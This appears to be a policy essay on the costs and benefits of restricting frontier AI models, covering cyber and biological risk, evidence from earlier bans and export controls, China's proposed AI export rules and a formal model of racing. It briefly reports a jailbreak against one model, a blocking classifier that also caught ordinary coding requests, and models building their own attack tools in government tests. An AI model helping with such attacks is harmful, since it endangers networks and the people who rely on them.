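Supporters also reply that defenders do not lose their advantage when an open-weight model catches up with Mythos Preview, because by then they may have a better model. This happened in 2026, when vetted organisations had Mythos 5 two months before Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, and OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra in early September.

The difference between the models was large. GPT-6 Astra succeeded every time in the Zero Energy tests, in which AISI gave the models only an objective. Help Net Security reports that the models devised their own techniques and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier simulated networks. A defender with a model like GPT-6 Astra might find weaknesses that an attacker with GLM-5.3 would miss.

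But those tests measured attacking, so they show little about how well the same models would defend. A stronger model helps a defender most with tasks that depend on skill, such as finding harder flaws, writing and testing patches, or noticing an intrusion. At one bank in Glasswing, Mythos Preview helped detect and stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million. But a stronger model cannot make a hospital restart its servers or replace a machine that no longer gets updates. If a published fix for an old flaw hasn't been installed, an attacker needs only a model good enough to exploit the flaw, even if the defender's model is better.

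The advantage also lasts only while the leader keeps building better models and lets defenders use them. An order like the one in June, which took the newest models away from vetted defenders too, would end that advantage just as open-weight models were catching up.

### Why biology is different

Most of this argument depends on people being able to repair software. Biological weaknesses have no equivalent of a patch, and defences such as vaccines and stockpiles can take years to prepare. Screening orders for synthetic DNA is quicker but works only if suppliers around the world take part.

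The same delay therefore leaves far more people unprotected, but each month of it may prevent more harm. The patching formula shows why. Suppose that attacks do harm in proportion to how much is still exposed, and that defenders work at the same pace whether or not a government restricts the model. The harm that a delay of *D* months prevents, measured in months of attacks on a completely unprotected world, is then:

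(*h* / ln 2) × (1 − 2^(−*D*/*h*))

For a delay of seven months, with an invented 36 months for biology, the results are:

| Time defenders need to halve the exposure | Still exposed when the delay ends | Harm prevented by the delay |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months (software, fast) | 9% | 2.6 months of attacks |
| 6 months (software, slow) | 45% | 4.8 months of attacks |
| 36 months (biology) | 87% | 6.5 months of attacks |

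Organisations that patch their software quickly would have been safe for much of the seven months anyway, so the delay prevents less harm to them. Almost everyone stays exposed to biological threats throughout, so they benefit from nearly the whole delay. But most of the biological danger remains when the delay ends, and a government that relied on the delay alone would only have postponed it.

The formula leaves out how likely an attack is and how many people it might kill, and the value of a month's delay depends on both. Making a biological weapon takes materials, equipment and laboratory skill as well as information, so attempts may be rare. But a single successful attack could do more damage than years of cybercrime.

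The lag measured in cyber tests may not apply to biology, and AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from its results. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 blocks fewer sensitive biological questions than the American models it was compared with, but this does not show that its answers would help anyone build a weapon. If a future open-weight model gave such help, its developer could not take the weights back, and the defences would still be years away.

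## What bans cost the country that imposes them

Opponents of restriction predict that bans drive customers abroad, slow the use of AI at home and hold back the country's own laboratories. Two bans provide evidence on part of this. Americans went without Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for about 18 days in June 2026, and Italians went without ChatGPT for four weeks in 2023. Because both bans were short, American controls on satellites and encryption, which lasted for years, are also useful evidence.

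### Anthropic's sales after the suspension

Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days when Anthropic withdrew it, so few customers could have come to depend on it. Anthropic also kept all its other models running, including Opus 4.8, so customers had an easy substitute. The June suspension therefore shows what happens when customers lose a company's newest model but keep its previous one.

Nobody has published a measurement of the work that customers lost in those 18 days. The closest evidence is Anthropic's revenue. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* takes figures for the second and third quarters from the company's amended filing with the Securities and Exchange Commission. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* gives $16.3 billion for the first half of the year, and subtraction gives the first quarter:

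| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Growth on the previous quarter |
|---|---|---|
| January to March | $4.7 billion | |
| April to June (includes the suspension) | $11.56 billion | 144% |
| July to September | $16.96 billion | 47% |

Anthropic's revenue more than doubled in the second quarter even though the suspension took up its last 18 days. Growth was much slower in the third quarter, when both models were back. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes the slowdown to unpopular models, Fable's data-retention terms, competition from OpenAI's Astra and perhaps a seasonal dip in usage. Customers who left in June and stayed away would also have reduced third-quarter sales, but the totals don't show by how much. Mowshowitz adds that Anthropic struggled compared with OpenAI, among others. Customers who moved from Anthropic to OpenAI were not lost to the United States.

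A rough calculation suggests the direct loss was small. Anthropic's second-quarter revenue averaged $127 million a day. If Fable 5 would have brought in a tenth of that (an invented share), and none of its users bought anything else from the company instead, Anthropic would have lost about $230 million, or 2% of the quarter's revenue.

Anthropic accepted a loss of similar size in 2025, when it cut off businesses majority-owned by Chinese companies. An executive put the effect on revenue in the "low hundreds of millions of dollars", according to CNA's *AI giant Anthropic expands restrictions on Chinese entities*. Anthropic's revenue that year was $4.6 billion, so this lasting restriction probably cost it more, relative to its size, than the 18 days without its newest models.

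The suspension also took up the company's time while it was preparing to go public. Semafor's *Anthropic’s conflict with Washington complicates its IPO* reports that many Anthropic staff went to Washington that week to deal with officials. The company's prospectus lists the June restrictions among events that could hurt its business and warns that similar ones could follow. Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business*, a Reuters report on the prospectus, gives no figure for lost sales.

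Investors soon returned. In June, Insurance Journal put Anthropic's valuation at more than $900 billion, and by the autumn Reuters reported that the listing could value the company at $2 trillion. These figures are evidence against Paul Kedrosky's prediction that investors would value the laboratories less, although investors might have paid even more without the risk of another order.

Fable 5 was less useful to customers when it came back, because Anthropic had added a new classifier, a smaller model that screens requests, to block the technique that Amazon had reported. Financial Express' *Fable 5 is back* reports that the classifier stopped the technique in more than 99% of cases but also caught some ordinary coding and debugging requests, which then went to Opus 4.8. BridgeMind, a group that benchmarks models, scored Fable 5's debugging at 25.9 after its return, down from 86.2, and its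 refactoring (reorganising existing code) at 38.4, down from 73.6. IBTimes UK's *'Do Not Small Talk Me, I'm Expensive, I'm Paranoid'* notes that nobody had independently verified those scores.

Anthropic said it would refine the classifier over the following weeks. If that took long, honest programmers may have lost more from the new safeguards than from the 18 days without the model. A short ban can therefore do harm after it ends if the developer has to weaken the product to get the ban lifted.

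### How foreign customers and allies reacted

Michael Froman, president of the Council on Foreign Relations, compares Washington's power to cut off foreign users of American models with China's control of magnets and Iran's control of the Strait of Hormuz in *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance*. He writes that foreign buyers now have to choose between American models they could lose at any time and domestic or open-source ones. The open-source models are mostly Chinese, somewhat less capable than the best, and have their own risks. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) similarly says some countries may turn away from American AI, probably towards China's.

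Both are American predictions about what foreigners will do. Stefanie Kam of Nanyang Technological University in Singapore was more cautious, telling Insurance Journal that American firms could adapt to a narrow directive but that a sweeping one might push innovation offshore. The June directive had a sweeping effect but did not last long, so it did little to test her prediction.

Graylin and Rosenwasser name organisations that responded within days or weeks. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the day after the directive, and a day later Rio de Janeiro's city government published an open model built on Alibaba's Qwen. In Japan, Sakana AI advertised its Fugu Ultra as "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". Even Palantir, an American defence contractor, urged customers around the world to use open-weight models so that they could "control their fate".

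Graylin and Rosenwasser say the timing of the three releases was no coincidence. But GLM-5.2 was already in development before the directive, and Rio's model probably was too, so the suspension gave these developers a selling point rather than a reason to start building. Graylin and Rosenwasser also point to national AI projects that build on Qwen, including K2-Think in the United Arab Emirates. K2-Think came out in 2025, so the suspension can't have caused its developers to choose Qwen.

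Some allies kept dealing with Anthropic while its best models were offline. Pokee AI's *America's First AI Software Export Ban Leaves Anthropic's Flagship Models Dark* reports that Anthropic opened an office in Seoul on 18 June, signed a memorandum on AI safety and cybersecurity with South Korea's science ministry, and announced deals with companies including Naver and Samsung SDS. That account comes from a technology vendor's news digest. The parties had presumably been negotiating for some time, but the ministry and the companies went ahead when they could have postponed signing.

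Britain reacted similarly in the autumn, when it lobbied the White House to restore its AI Security Institute's access to new models. These are only two countries, and a government that decided in June to reduce its dependence on American AI might need years to do so. Early evidence suggests that allies complained about the risk but still wanted the models.

### What OpenRouter's 61% measures

Data from OpenRouter, a marketplace through which software developers can use hundreds of competing models, seem to show customers leaving. Graylin and Rosenwasser estimate that Chinese open-weight models accounted for about 61% of the use of OpenRouter's leading models in 2026. In late 2024, Chinese open-weight models had under 2% of its traffic. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reports that the five most-used models on OpenRouter in mid-July were all Chinese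 and open-weight.

This rise began well before the suspension. CodeSOTA's *One year of OpenRouter* (2026), based on a year of weekly data for the nine largest vendors, puts the Chinese share at 52% on 14 April, up from 15% a year earlier. On 2 June, ten days before the directive, the investor Tomasz Tunguz put open-weight models from all countries at 69.1% of the tokens he could classify.

Graylin and Rosenwasser date their 61% share only to 2026, so it may predate the ban. Even if it is from the end of June, the share could have reached about that level without the ban. CodeSOTA reports a rise of 37 percentage points in a year, or about 0.7 points a week. At that pace, a share of 52% in mid-April would have reached about 60% by 1 July. The comparison is approximate because the two sources don't count exactly the same models.

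Price is a more likely cause. In late June, Axios linked the surge to companies' efforts to spend less on AI. Three weeks later, it reported that companies had been switching from premium models to cheaper Chinese ones before Kimi K3 appeared.

OpenRouter is also a small and unusual part of the market. TBPN Digest's *Chinese open-source models dominate OpenRouter charts* (2026) estimates that it handles only 1 to 2% of the tokens language models process worldwide, and notes that its design favours open models. Its rankings exclude customers who buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic. According to Dataconomy, programming grew from 11% of its tokens to more than half during 2025, so the rankings mostly reflect what programmers choose.

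Chinese models' share of spending is smaller than their share of tokens because premium vendors' tokens cost 10 to 30 times as much, according to CodeSOTA. If Chinese models processed 61% of the tokens and every other token cost 10 times as much, they would account for about 14% of spending. At 30 times, they would account for 5%. Some American models are cheap, so the real figure is probably higher, but it must be far below 61%.

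Total traffic on the marketplace also rose about elevenfold in the year to April. Vendors outside China processed about six times as many tokens as before, even though their share fell from 85% to 48%. They kept their existing business but won less of the new business.

American developers still have reason to worry, because some American companies had already given automated work to Chinese models even without a ban forcing them to. Chris Clark, OpenRouter's chief operating officer, said that Chinese open-weight models were "disproportionately heavy in agentic flows run by U.S. firms", meaning work that a model carries out over many steps by itself. If Washington suspended an American model for much longer than 18 days, those companies would already know how to switch.

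### Italy's four weeks without ChatGPT

Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT at the end of March 2023 because of concerns about privacy. OpenAI restored the service on 28 April, after it had added age checks and a way for people to object to the use of their data in training. The ban came without warning and applied in only one country, so economists could use it as a natural experiment. They compared changes in Italy with changes elsewhere over the same days, a method called difference-in-differences:

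effect = (Italy after − Italy before) − (other countries after − other countries before)

Anything that affects all the countries equally cancels out. The method works only if Italy would otherwise have followed the same trend as the others.

Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, studied more than 8,000 users of the code-sharing site GitHub in Italy, Austria and France. They reported that Italians' output fell by about 50% in the first two business days after Italy blocked ChatGPT and then recovered. That figure was based on releases, which are finished versions of a program that other people can install. On a normal day, only about 2.4% of the users with a listed employer or organisation published one. The same users' broader activity showed no statistically significant fall, and users without a listed organisation showed no clear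 effect.

*The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), which replaced this paper, does not include the 50% figure. It covers more than 36,000 people, adds Spain to the comparison and counts a wider range of work. Kreitmeir and Raschky compared the four working days starting 27 March with the four starting 3 April and found no significant overall change in the quantity or quality of output. However, Italians closed fewer "issues", which are reported bugs and requests for changes.

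Less experienced programmers, those who had joined GitHub in 2017 or later, did better without ChatGPT. In the first two business days of the ban, they were about 10% more likely to do any productive work there, and project owners accepted a larger share of their proposed changes. ChatGPT's wrong answers may have been slowing beginners down, though Kreitmeir and Raschky could not rule out that it had just distracted them.

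Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, objected that four days is too short to measure a ban's effects, because software is developed in repeated rounds of design, coding, testing and feedback. They followed 88,022 users in Italy, France and Portugal from eight weeks before Italy's ban until four weeks after it. They found that losing ChatGPT reduced productivity by 6.4% and programmers' use of new programming languages by 8.4%. When ChatGPT returned, knowledge-sharing activities, such as reviewing other people's code, rose by 9.6%.

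Bonabi and colleagues found that access to ChatGPT raised beginners' productivity the most, while Kreitmeir and Raschky found that losing access helped them. Both might be right if beginners gained from a few days without wrong answers but later missed the help. The study by Bonabi and colleagues is longer, so it is a better guide to what a lasting ban would do. However, its productivity measure counts new projects, code changes and proposed changes, not the quality of the work.

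Italians could also get round the ban. Google searches for virtual private networks (VPNs), which can make a user appear to be in another country, jumped in the following days, as did the use of Tor, a network that hides where users are. Kreitmeir and Raschky therefore think their estimates may understate the effect of losing access. GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot, and the newly launched Claude and Bard also kept working during the ban. Bonabi and colleagues tested whether VPNs and rival chatbots had distorted their results and concluded that neither had mattered much.

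*Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) estimated how much of each industry's work ChatGPT could do, then compared the share prices of Italian companies with those of European companies of similar size and profitability in the same industry. During Italy's ban on ChatGPT, shares in Italian companies with high exposure did about 9% worse than shares in those with low exposure. Smaller and newer companies suffered most.

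The Italian stock market as a whole did not change significantly. Bertomeu and colleagues suggest that the ban may have slightly helped large, established companies by taking a useful tool away from their smaller rivals. The 9% therefore measures the difference in the ban's effect between companies, not a loss to the Italian economy.

The gap is also too large to be the cost of four weeks without a chatbot. A company worth 15 times its annual profit would lose only about 0.6% of its value if it lost an entire month's profit. If the ban caused the gap, investors must have feared something longer-lasting, such as stricter European rules on AI. Bertomeu and colleagues found no notable rebound in the two months after ChatGPT returned, and they too suggest that the ban may have damaged investors' confidence in the longer term.

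The peer-reviewed version, *The impact of generative AI on information processing* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), concentrates instead on financial analysts, and its abstract omits the 9% figure. During the ban, analysts in Italy used AI less and published fewer earnings forecasts than foreign analysts who covered the same companies. Forecasts also became less accurate. This finding is narrower than the share-price result but easier to interpret, because it compares people doing the same job with and without the tool.

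None of these studies is a good guide to the effects of a long ban on a frontier model. ChatGPT had been public for only four months when Italy blocked it, and few businesses had reorganised their work around it. Many companies now let models carry out long tasks by themselves, so losing every frontier model for a year would probably reduce programmers' activity by much more than 6%. Losing one model might disrupt work less than it did in 2023, because close substitutes are now common. A VPN would not have restored access in June 2026, because Anthropic had switched its models off everywhere.

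Italy also did not make the product it banned, so its experience shows what users lose, but not the export sales and research a country may lose by banning its own companies' models.

### Satellites and weak ciphers

The best precedents for those losses are older American export controls. In March 1999 the United States put commercial satellites under the State Department's arms-export rules, after investigations into whether two American manufacturers had helped China improve its rockets. The rules also covered foreign satellites that contained American parts, so European manufacturers had a reason to stop using those parts. One of them, now called Thales Alenia Space, advertised satellites free of the American rules and sold them to Chinese and other customers. In 2014 the government moved most commercial satellites back to the Commerce Department's less restrictive list.

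American manufacturers lost market share during those 15 years and blamed the rules, but how much of the loss the rules caused is still disputed. Orders for communications satellites collapsed after the telecoms bust of the early 2000s, and European manufacturers, which had government support, were becoming stronger anyway. A company's own estimate of lost orders is also hard to check, because nobody knows which supplier the customer would otherwise have chosen.

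Sakana AI advertises Fugu Ultra with the same pitch that European satellite makers used, and the precedent suggests that it will win customers if the controls last. But a satellite operator may keep a satellite for 15 years, so a manufacturer that loses an order waits a long time for the next one. Most users of an AI model can return to their old supplier within days. A brief suspension should therefore do less lasting damage to AI sales than to satellite sales, unless customers have built their systems around another model in the meantime.

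The controls on encryption are a closer match in one respect, because they also covered software. For much of the 1990s, American companies could generally export mass-market software only if its encryption keys were no longer than 40 bits. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and in 1995 a French computer scientist broke one in eight days by trying the possibilities on ordinary workstations. Netscape, which made the leading web browser, offered a version with strong encryption to Americans and a version with weak encryption to everyone else. Many Americans used the weak version too, because they had to prove their location to get the strong one.

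The United States dropped most of its limits on exporting strong encryption in 2000, but many web servers continued to accept the weak "export-grade" ciphers so that old software would still work. This was still making American websites less secure in 2015, when researchers published two attacks, FREAK and Logjam. Someone who could intercept the traffic between a browser and a vulnerable website could make the connection use an export-grade cipher and then break it.

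The encryption controls and the June directive both targeted foreigners but left people at home with less protection. To satisfy the government, developers also weakened both the 40-bit browser and the version of Fable 5 that returned in July. But the weakened model probably won't stay in use for decades, because Anthropic runs it on its own computers and can change the safeguards for everyone at once.

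The comparison with encryption is weaker when it comes to danger, because encryption mainly protects people, while a model like Mythos can attack as well as defend. Competent programmers abroad could also write their own encryption from published mathematics, but very few organisations can afford to train such a model. The failure of the encryption controls is therefore good evidence that a weak export version can harm the country that requires it, but poor evidence that foreigners could replace a frontier model as easily.

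### Sales, adoption and research

Slower adoption is the cost with the most direct evidence. Bonabi and colleagues measured a drop of about 6% in programmers' activity when one popular tool became unavailable, and analysts in Italy published fewer forecasts. These are moderate losses in two occupations over four weeks. Nobody has measured the effect on a whole economy, or of a ban that lasted long enough for people to change how they work.

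The evidence of lost sales is stronger for long restrictions than for short ones. The satellite rules probably cost American manufacturers some foreign orders over 15 years, although nobody has settled how many. The June suspension had no clear effect on Anthropic's revenue, and use of Chinese models on OpenRouter was already rising well before it. If foreign governments did begin planning in June to rely less on American models, any lost sales would appear over several years.

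There is very little evidence that the suspension slowed research. A few days after the directive, the technology analyst David Linthicum told Fortune (2026) that this kind of regulation has a "chilling effect" on research, and that OpenAI might hesitate to release its next model. But a company that hesitates to release a model can still build it. Anthropic later released Opus 5 and Opus 5.5.

The ban on foreign employees threatened research more directly. Graylin and Rosenwasser write that up to 70% of the technical staff at leading American laboratories are foreign-born, and that a ban on foreign nationals therefore keeps most of those laboratories' engineers from using their own best models. That overstates the number affected, because many foreign-born engineers have become American citizens. Still, keeping the remaining foreign nationals from using the newest models for a year could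 harm research, and the 18-day ban was too short to show how much.

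## Whether rivals restrict their own models

A country loses less by restricting its models if its rivals restrict theirs too. Opponents of restriction usually assume that rivals won't. China is the obvious test of that assumption because its developers publish the strongest open-weight models and its government already reviews AI services before the public can use them.

### A review system built for content

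China issued rules on recommendation algorithms in 2021, on deepfakes and other synthetic media in 2022, and on generative AI in 2023. According to Graylin and Rosenwasser, a company must pass a security assessment and file its model with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, before offering an AI service to the public. The product must then display its filing number. More than 700 large models had completed the filing by the end of 2025, or about 25 a month since the generative-AI rules took effect. The regulator can fine, suspend or blacklist companies that break the rules.

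Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that if American caution depended on China's, "the reciprocity had already been there". But Chinese regulators have mostly focused on the content that models learn from and produce. The South China Morning Post's *China proposes stricter curbs on training data and models* describes draft guidance from October 2023 that would have blocked training material with more than 5% illegal content. In China that category includes incitement to violence, pornography, rumours and superstition, and the authorities also censor political topics such as Taiwan's status. Developers would also have had to check what users typed, so that models generated "positive content", but none of these checks would reveal whether a model can break into a bank's network.

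Later tests of Chinese models suggest the same gap. Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 both came out while these rules were in force, and evaluators found that their safeguards did little to stop them from helping with attacks.

MacCarthy argues in *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* (2026) that China's review system was set up to control content but is "easily adaptable" to safety. He is right about the legal powers, since a regulator that can block a chatbot for its answers about Taiwan can also block one that helps users hack. The testing would be harder to adapt, because testing for hacking ability requires simulated networks and expert attackers. The filing requirement also applies to public-facing services, so it is unclear whether it would stop a developer from posting a model's weights for foreigners to download.

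### From private meetings to a draft rule

In spring 2026 Beijing began to treat advanced AI as something to keep in China. In April the state planning agency ordered Meta to unwind its $2 billion purchase of Manus, a Chinese-founded start-up that had moved to Singapore. In May a group of legal experts proposed a tiered system for open-source AI, with a simple filing for basic tools, security reviews for more advanced ones, and a ban on public release or foreign use of the most sensitive frontier models.

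Over the next few weeks the Ministry of Commerce met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limits on foreign access to their best models, including unreleased ones. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026), a Reuters report based on three unnamed sources, says the talks covered closed and open models. One source said officials also discussed making any leak or theft of proprietary AI technology an offence under the national security law.

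The talks did not stop the biggest open-weight release of the summer. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July, and within a day the model had overtaken Anthropic's Fable 5 on a widely watched coding leaderboard. The next day President Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai to "seize this rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source", though he also warned about the risks of AI, according to The Wire China (2026). Moonshot published the weights before the end of July. Meanwhile, the *Financial Times* reported that the ministry had asked companies about limiting foreign downloads of model weights, according to The Business Times' *China considers tighter export controls on AI models and chips* (2026).

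Beijing would give up a lot by ending those downloads. In September the commerce ministry said that people around the world had downloaded Chinese models more than 10 billion times, according to 羊城派's *商务部：中国的人工智能大模型全球累计下载量突破100亿次* (2026). Four weeks later the ministry proposed export controls on AI.

### What the October proposal covers

The proposal of 16 October, MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), would add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export or may export only with a licence. (MOFCOM is the Ministry of Commerce, which issued it jointly with the science ministry.) Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), an analysis by a Beijing law firm, counts six proposed bans and 17 licence requirements in AI. These are the entries that matter most here, as Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026)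 sets them out:

| Technology | Proposed rule |
|---|---|
| AI that generates malicious code and adapts it to avoid detection, if it can attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems | Ban |
| High-performance agents used in those same sensitive settings | Ban |
| Large models trained on China's "core data" and offered as services | Ban |
| AI-assisted discovery of vulnerabilities, above set benchmarks | Licence |
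| Weights, source code and design of any large model that took at least 10²⁶ operations to train, has at least 2 trillion parameters, or ranks in the global top 10 for certain capabilities | Licence |
| Some chip designs, and technology for linking more than 10,000 AI chips | Licence |

The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports that the size threshold applies only to models trained on "important data", but both law firms treat models trained on such data as a separate entry.

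According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), no released Chinese model appeared to have used 10²⁶ operations in training as of 20 October, and the largest training run had used about a fifth of that. Four Chinese models, including Kimi K3, had more than 2 trillion parameters. None of the four was from Z.ai, so the size threshold would not cover its GLM-5.3, the open-weight model that came closest to Mythos Preview. GLM-5.3 might still need a licence as one of the world's top 10 models, but the draft does not name an organisation to rank them.

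The exemptions may matter more than the thresholds. The controls do not cover technology that is already public. In answers reproduced in IT之家's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026), the ministry promises automatic licences, in effect approval on filing, to developers that want to open-source a restricted model. Foreigners could also use such a model through an app or programming interface without a licence, but a company would need one to install the model on servers abroad.

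China's draft would let foreigners use the models but regulate who gets a copy. The American directive of June did almost the reverse, barring foreigners from using models whose weights stayed with Anthropic.

Akin says the automatic licences apply only to technologies in the licence group, so much depends on how officials classify a general-purpose model that can both find flaws and write attacks. Jincheng Tongda & Neal think it may matter whether a system is mainly meant for sensitive targets. If so, a model like GLM-5.3 would probably need only a licence, and its developer could still publish the weights.

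The catalogue was apparently still a draft in early December. After the consultation closed on 15 November, a state-media commentary, Global Times' *The 'technology export barriers' label cannot be pinned on China* (2026), still described the controls as proposed. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), dated 3 December, described them the same way, although the firm may have written it during the consultation.

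One part, in force since 16 October, requires companies to register with the ministry before they transfer a listed technology abroad, license it to foreigners or sell control of it to them. Registration is not a permit, and so far it does not seem to have blocked open releases. Within a week DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and completed open-source releases and foreign licensing, according to a state-media account cited in etnet's *【ＡＩ】玉淵譚天：DeepSeek及MiniMax已完成開源和海外授權使用* (2026).

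The proposal could increase open releases in the short run. ChinaTalk points out that companies have a reason to publish their largest models before the rule becomes final, because technology that is already public will be exempt. In the long run, registration and licensing would give officials advance notice of important releases and a procedure they could tighten. In *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, the columnist Thorbecke interprets the proposal as a signal that Beijing can shut off the flow of open models, though it is not doing so now.

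### Safety, advantage and fear of Mythos

The ministry says the controls are for safety. Its spokesperson cited the risk that "non-state actors or malicious entities" would attack critical infrastructure, and said the controls would help keep AI under human control. The risk from such groups explains the ban on malicious-code tools well, but it is a much weaker reason to control chip designs and giant computing clusters, since ransomware gangs do not build either.

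ChinaTalk classes those controls, and the ones on frontier models, as mainly protecting intellectual property. In recent years the ministry has used the catalogue largely for technologies that give China leverage over other countries, such as rare earth processing. But Xi has said that protecting intellectual property is a matter of national security, so Chinese officials may not distinguish between the two as sharply as outsiders do.

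Two of Reuters' sources said the authorities were also deeply worried that Washington might use Mythos against Chinese interests. Zhou Hongyi, founder of the security company 360, responded that China needed to develop its own Mythos.

These motives would lead a government to do quite different things:

| Motive | Likely policy | Effect on the spread of open-weight models | Effect on the country's own AI development |
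|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Test models and hold back dangerous ones, at home as well as abroad | Less spread | May slow it |
| Keeping an advantage | Keep weights and designs inside the country | Less spread | Little or none |
| Fear of a rival's models | Block the rival's products and build an equivalent | No direct effect | May speed it up |

If China closed its best models to keep an advantage, criminals elsewhere would have fewer capable models to download, and defenders everywhere would have more time to prepare. A hospital worried about ransomware would benefit as much as if China had closed them for safety. But a government worried about a military race would gain very little, because Chinese companies could keep building more capable models, and the Chinese army and intelligence services could use them.

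So far, fear has mostly led China and the United States to restrict each other's models, which does not make either country's developers hold back their own. The Chinese authorities told users to uninstall Anthropic's models, citing security flaws, and Alibaba banned its staff from using the company's coding tool. The News International's *China may restrict access to its most advanced AI models* reports that Alibaba's ban followed the discovery of code meant to detect users in China. Anthropic said it had added the code to combat distillation and would remove it. In the United States, MacCarthy notes, the Defense Department and other agencies ban Chinese models from government systems.

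### A model of a race without trust

*Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, is the best-known formal account of why competitors neglect safety. In their model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has an ability level and chooses a safety level *q*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (enough to rule out disaster). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its ability minus *q*. The team with the highest score wins and avoids disaster with probability equal to its *q*.

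A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely, where *e* measures enmity. When *e* is 0, a team does not care who wins, and when *e* is 1, it considers losing as bad as a disaster.

Take two teams that know each other's abilities, with the leader ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety level *q*, the follower can overtake only by choosing a level just below *q* − Δ. It would then get about *q* − Δ, compared with (1 − *e*)*q* if it let the leader win. Overtaking therefore pays whenever *q* is greater than Δ/*e*, and the highest safety level the leader can keep without provoking it is:

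*q* = Δ/*e*, up to a maximum of 1

With a lead of 0.5 and *e* at 1, the leader can take half of the full precautions. If *e* falls to 0.5, the leader can take all of them. If the teams are level, neither can take any.

More teams and more enmity can both raise the danger, but so, surprisingly, can knowing more about each other's progress. In one example, two teams have an enmity (*e*) of 1, and their abilities are drawn at random from a range as wide as the speed a team gains by dropping every precaution. The chance of disaster is 50% if neither team knows any of the abilities, even its own, and averages about 67% if both know them all. With a range twice as wide, the figures are zero and about 42%. A team that knows the race is close also knows that a small cut in safety will win it, whereas a team without that knowledge would be giving up safety for an uncertain gain.

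The model supports opponents of restriction in one respect, because a leader with a close and hostile rival can take few precautions without risking its lead. It also supports those who would use a lead to improve safety, since a larger lead (Δ) lets the leader take more precautions. But it is limited evidence for either side, because it assumes that teams choose their safety level only once, that there is a single prize, and that nobody can sign or enforce an agreement. It also omits criminals who might misuse the winner's product, and it fits pacing better than access restrictions, which need not slow development.

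For this debate, the formal model's most important omission is that followers can learn from the leader, since it treats each team's ability as fixed. Chinese developers learn from American AI models through distillation and other means. If withholding an AI model slows them down, the leader keeps more of Δ than the formal model would suggest and can be more cautious without being overtaken. Publishing the AI model would shrink Δ, so the same caution would be more likely to let a rival overtake the leader.

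### What the dialogue has produced

Chinese and American officials discussed AI during trade talks in September, and China Daily called the exchanges candid and constructive (*Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*, 2026). Days later, after Trump met Xi, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). China described dialogue with the United States as an "important pathway" for advancing AI (The Express Tribune, *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI*, 2026).

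In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the US and China had established the dialogue and were setting up a direct channel to warn each other about serious AI incidents. He also expected them to share best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. Later that month, he said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this.

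The known results by early December were a warning channel and an unwritten understanding about military decisions. Neither limits who may use a model or how quickly anyone builds the next one.

The channel could still be useful, and the race model gives little reason to worry about it. In that model, the danger comes from information about who is ahead. Governments can report an accident or explain a testing method without revealing much about that, though exchanging test scores would reveal more. MacCarthy wants the two countries to go further and review models before release for cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks. His plan would require hosts such as Hugging Face to check that foreign open-weight models had passed American safety tests. This would cover Chinese models without Beijing's agreement, but only on sites subject to American law.

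### Whether one country's restraint caused the other's

No public evidence shows that restraint in one country has led to restraint in the other. Anthropic restricted access to Mythos in April, Washington suspended its successors in June, and Chinese officials were discussing limits of their own by early July. But according to Reuters, Mythos worried Chinese officials because of what it could do and who controlled it. They were not responding to an American concession, and Zhou reacted by calling for a Chinese equivalent.

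The timing fits other explanations too. According to the state-media account in etnet, officials began preparing the revision in the first half of 2026, so they may have started before or after Anthropic announced Mythos. Chinese companies had also come close enough to the frontier to have something worth protecting. And Beijing had used the catalogue in an earlier dispute with Washington, adding algorithms in 2020 after the first Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok unless its American assets were sold.

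There is better evidence that China borrowed the form of its controls. The ministry said that other major economies already restricted such technologies and that it had followed international practice. Its threshold of 10²⁶ operations matches those in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI and California's law on frontier models. But a government can copy a rival's rules for its own reasons, without offering to hold back if the rival does.

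Z.ai's short delay before publishing GLM-5.3's weights is the closest a Chinese developer has come to restraint, but the company is not known to have linked the delay to anything American companies did. There is just as little sign that Chinese practice influenced the US government. Chinese companies had been filing their models with regulators for years before Washington restricted a model, and American officials then cited a jailbreak and the state of their own networks.

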